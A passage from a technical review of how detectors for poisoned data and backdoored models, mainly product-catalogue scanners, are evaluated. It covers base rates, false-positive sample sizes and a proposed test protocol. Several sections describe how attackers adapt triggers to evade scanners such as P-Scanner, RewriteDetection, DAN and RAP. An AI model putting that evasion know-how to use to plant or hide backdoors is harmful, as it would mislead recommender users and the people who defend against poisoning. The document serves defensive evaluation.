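A test in which half of the items are poisoned gives a much higher precision than a scan of a real catalogue would. The same is true of F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

GuardAgent's F1 on Amazon titles was 0.92. With the same detection rate and false positive rate, its F1 would be about 0.06 in a catalogue where 0.1% of items are poisoned.

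GuardAgent's accuracy, the share of all items it classifies correctly, would instead rise from 93% to 97%, but a scanner that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%.

The detection rate depends only on the poisoned items and the false positive rate only on the clean ones, so a change in the proportion of poisoned items does not by itself change either rate. They are the best figures to compare across studies, but only the GuardAgent and SemanticShield papers report both.

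### Thresholds

Even when the detection rate and false positive rate (FPR) are both known, two scanners are hard to rank if one catches more poisoned items but also raises more false alarms. Testers usually adjust the scanners to the same FPR, say 0.1%, and then compare their detection rates. For P-Scanner and GuardAgent, the tester could do this by setting a threshold on the probability of a "yes" answer.

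Wang and colleagues don't explain why they set RewriteDetection's threshold at 0.1. If they chose the best of several values using the test descriptions, the results would be too favourable. Li and colleagues varied SemanticShield's two cut-offs on the film data and found that detection stayed stable over a wide range, but a catalogue with more obscure items might need a different cut-off for how many of them a user can choose.

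### Counting only successful attacks

Yang and colleagues tested GuardAgent only on altered titles that had increased an item's recommendations, so the detection rate doesn't cover failed attempts. Suppose sellers alter 1,000 titles and 300 of the changes increase recommendations. If a scanner flags 264 of those 300 (88%) and 350 of the other 700 (50%), its detection rate for all attempts is 61% (614 of 1,000).

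Both rates are useful. The 88% applies to the titles that distort recommendations, while the 61% is the chance of catching a seller who tries to distort them. The second rate could also exceed the first, because a clumsy edit may be easy to detect but fail to promote the item.

Success also depends on the recommender. A different recommender might favour a different 300 titles, which would change GuardAgent's published detection rate even though GuardAgent never queries the recommender.

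### How many clean items a low FPR requires

Suppose a scanner has a false positive rate of p and the tester scans n independent clean items. The chance of no false alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

A test with no false alarms on 300 clean items shows only that the false positive rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean items, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

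Some of the published tests are too small to confirm a very low false positive rate (FPR). The Yelp dataset has 1,318 businesses, so even a scanner that flagged none of their real names could have an FPR of up to 0.23%. Li and colleagues' film test gives a tighter limit. Its lowest FPR, 0.03%, matches two false alarms among 6,040 genuine users, so the true rate could be up to about 0.10%, assuming none of those users was in SemanticShield's training data.

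Testing 3,000 clean items is too few to reliably show an FPR below 0.1%, because a good scanner can still raise an occasional false alarm. A scanner with a true FPR of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of raising none in 3,000 items. With 20,000 clean items, the upper limit on the FPR stays below 0.1% even with 12 false alarms, and the same scanner has about a 79% chance of raising 12 or fewer.

### SCR's test on unpoisoned data

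Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested a detector for poisoned training images on three attacked datasets and on the original, unpoisoned versions. SCR starts with a classifier that has been through training on the suspect images and converts each image into a list of numbers, h. It then finds the mixture of 30 trusted images from the same class that comes closest to h, and subtracts it:

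r = h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ.

hⱼ is the list for trusted image j, and the weights αⱼ are never negative and add up to 1. Images with the same trigger tend to have remainders r that point in the same direction. SCR looks for a class in which this shared direction is unusually strong compared with other classes, then flags the images in that class whose remainders extend furthest in that direction. The trusted images also set the threshold, which is about 2.5 standard deviations above their average when there are 30 of them and the default settings are used.

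SCR's average FPR was between 0.2% and 2% on the attacked datasets, but it removed nothing from the clean versions. The three training sets contain 200,000 images in total, so the 3/n rule would seem to put the FPR below 0.0015%.

However, the rule assumes that each decision is independent, and SCR's decisions about images in the same class are not, because it removes an image only if it has already judged the class suspicious. The datasets have 310 classes in total, which would give an upper limit of about 1% for the chance of wrongly suspecting a class. One such mistake could remove many images at once. When Yang, Huang and colleagues skipped the class check on the attacked datasets, the average FPR rose to between 47% and 63%.

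If a scanner mistakes a brand name in product titles for a trigger, a seller with 400 listings under that brand may receive 400 false alarms from one error. A test on 3,000 titles from 30 sellers is therefore much weaker evidence than a test on 3,000 titles from 3,000 sellers.

A clean-only run is particularly important for detectors that compare cases with each other, such as SCR and SemanticShield, because poisoned cases can affect which clean ones they flag. P-Scanner checks each title separately, so poisoned titles elsewhere in the catalogue do not affect its FPR, but measuring that rate still requires a large sample of clean titles.

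### Attackers who adapt to the scanner

The average detection rate over a fixed set of triggers overstates how well a scanner would perform against attackers who can try many wordings and keep the one it detects least often. Suppose P-Scanner's detection rates for different trigger words are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. A test with random words would give an average of about 75%, but an attacker who tried 1,000 words on a copy of the scanner would find one that it detects only about 50% of the time.

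An attacker could realistically make an approximate copy of RewriteDetection, since Ning and colleagues describe its training procedure and used public titles and a public paraphraser. Adapting TextSimu to evade the detector would take even less work, because an attacker could add RewriteDetection's score to the feedback TextSimu already uses.

Tests on images show that a detector's results can depend heavily on the attack. The Blended attack mixes a fixed pattern into training images, and a version called Adap-Blend makes the poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones inside the model. In Yang, Huang and colleagues' comparison on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the detector FLARE caught 97.8% of the poisoned images from Blended but 1% of those from Adap-Blend. Another detector, SCR, caught 100% and 98.6%, but its false positive rate rose from 1.1% to 3.6%.

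There is less evidence for text. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes DAN, which measures how far a text's internal representation is from those of clean texts in each layer of the poisoned model. In tests on film reviews, the attackers trained the backdoor to keep these distances small. DAN still clearly outperformed the other detectors because the distances stayed large in some layers and DAN uses the largest one.

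*RAP* describes a defence that adds a chosen word to the input. The word lowers the model's confidence in a particular answer for clean text but has little effect if a trigger is present. The paper notes that an attacker might get around this by using triggers that change from text to text, or by training the model so that the added word has little effect on clean text too. It leaves both for future work.

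*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tests a detector for models that generate images from written prompts. The detector looks for unusual attention to the marker that ends each prompt, so the adaptive attacker avoided changing how the model treats that marker. AUC fell from 78.6% to 74.3% for one version of the detector and from 86.0% to 82.8% for the other. The adaptation also made the attack less effective, and these figures include only successful attacks. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many attacks the detector would catch at an FPR of 0.1%.

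These results give little reason to trust catalogue scanners. DAN, RAP and the picture-model detector all examine how the poisoned model behaves, so an attacker has to change the backdoor itself to avoid them, and may weaken it. P-Scanner reads only the title, so an attacker can avoid it by choosing a different word before planting the backdoor.

### A test protocol for catalogue scanners

The following test would make the results of different scanners comparable. The sample sizes are suggestions.

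1. Collect 20,000 clean titles from each of three product domains that the scanner's training data did not cover, such as hotels, cosmetics and board games. Take only one or two titles from each seller. Scan them unchanged and report the FPR for each domain with its 95% interval.

2. Choose 50 triggers of each of four types: characters, words, sentences, and changes to spacing or punctuation. Insert each one into 200 titles per domain and report its detection rate. With 200 titles, the margin of error for one trigger is at most about 7 percentage points. If detection rates for different words have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 50 words has a margin of about 6 points. Adding titles would hardly narrow that margin, but adding words would.

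3. For scanners that check descriptions, include both honest and promotional edits by a language model. Report the FPR for the honest edits, and give separate detection rates for the promotional edits that succeeded and those that failed.

4. Give an attacker a copy of the scanner and 1,000 candidate words. The attacker chooses the word that the scanner flags least often on one set of titles, and the tester measures its detection rate on another set, because a word can do well on the first set partly by luck. Then train a recommender with that word to confirm that it still works as a trigger.

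5. Set each scanner's threshold on separate clean titles, aiming for an FPR of 0.1%, and compare detection rates at that threshold.

6. Report the time and money needed to scan one item, along with the hardware or the model's price. Ning and colleagues measured the delay to each recommendation, which leaves out the cost of scanning the catalogue. Steps 1 and 2 take 180,000 scans, or about $1,000 at the price estimated earlier for GuardAgent.

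7. Remove the flagged items and measure ASR and H@1 on the same requests before and after. For comparison, repeat the measurement after removing only the items that are really poisoned, and again after removing the same number of items at random. Yang, Huang and colleagues used similar controls when they retrained their image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, overall accuracy after SCR's removals was within 0.3 percentage points of the result for perfect removal, but accuracy on the attacked class was 2.3 points lower. A recommender could likewise keep its average accuracy while getting worse at recommending foreign-language titles, so the tester should also report H@1 for smaller groups of items.
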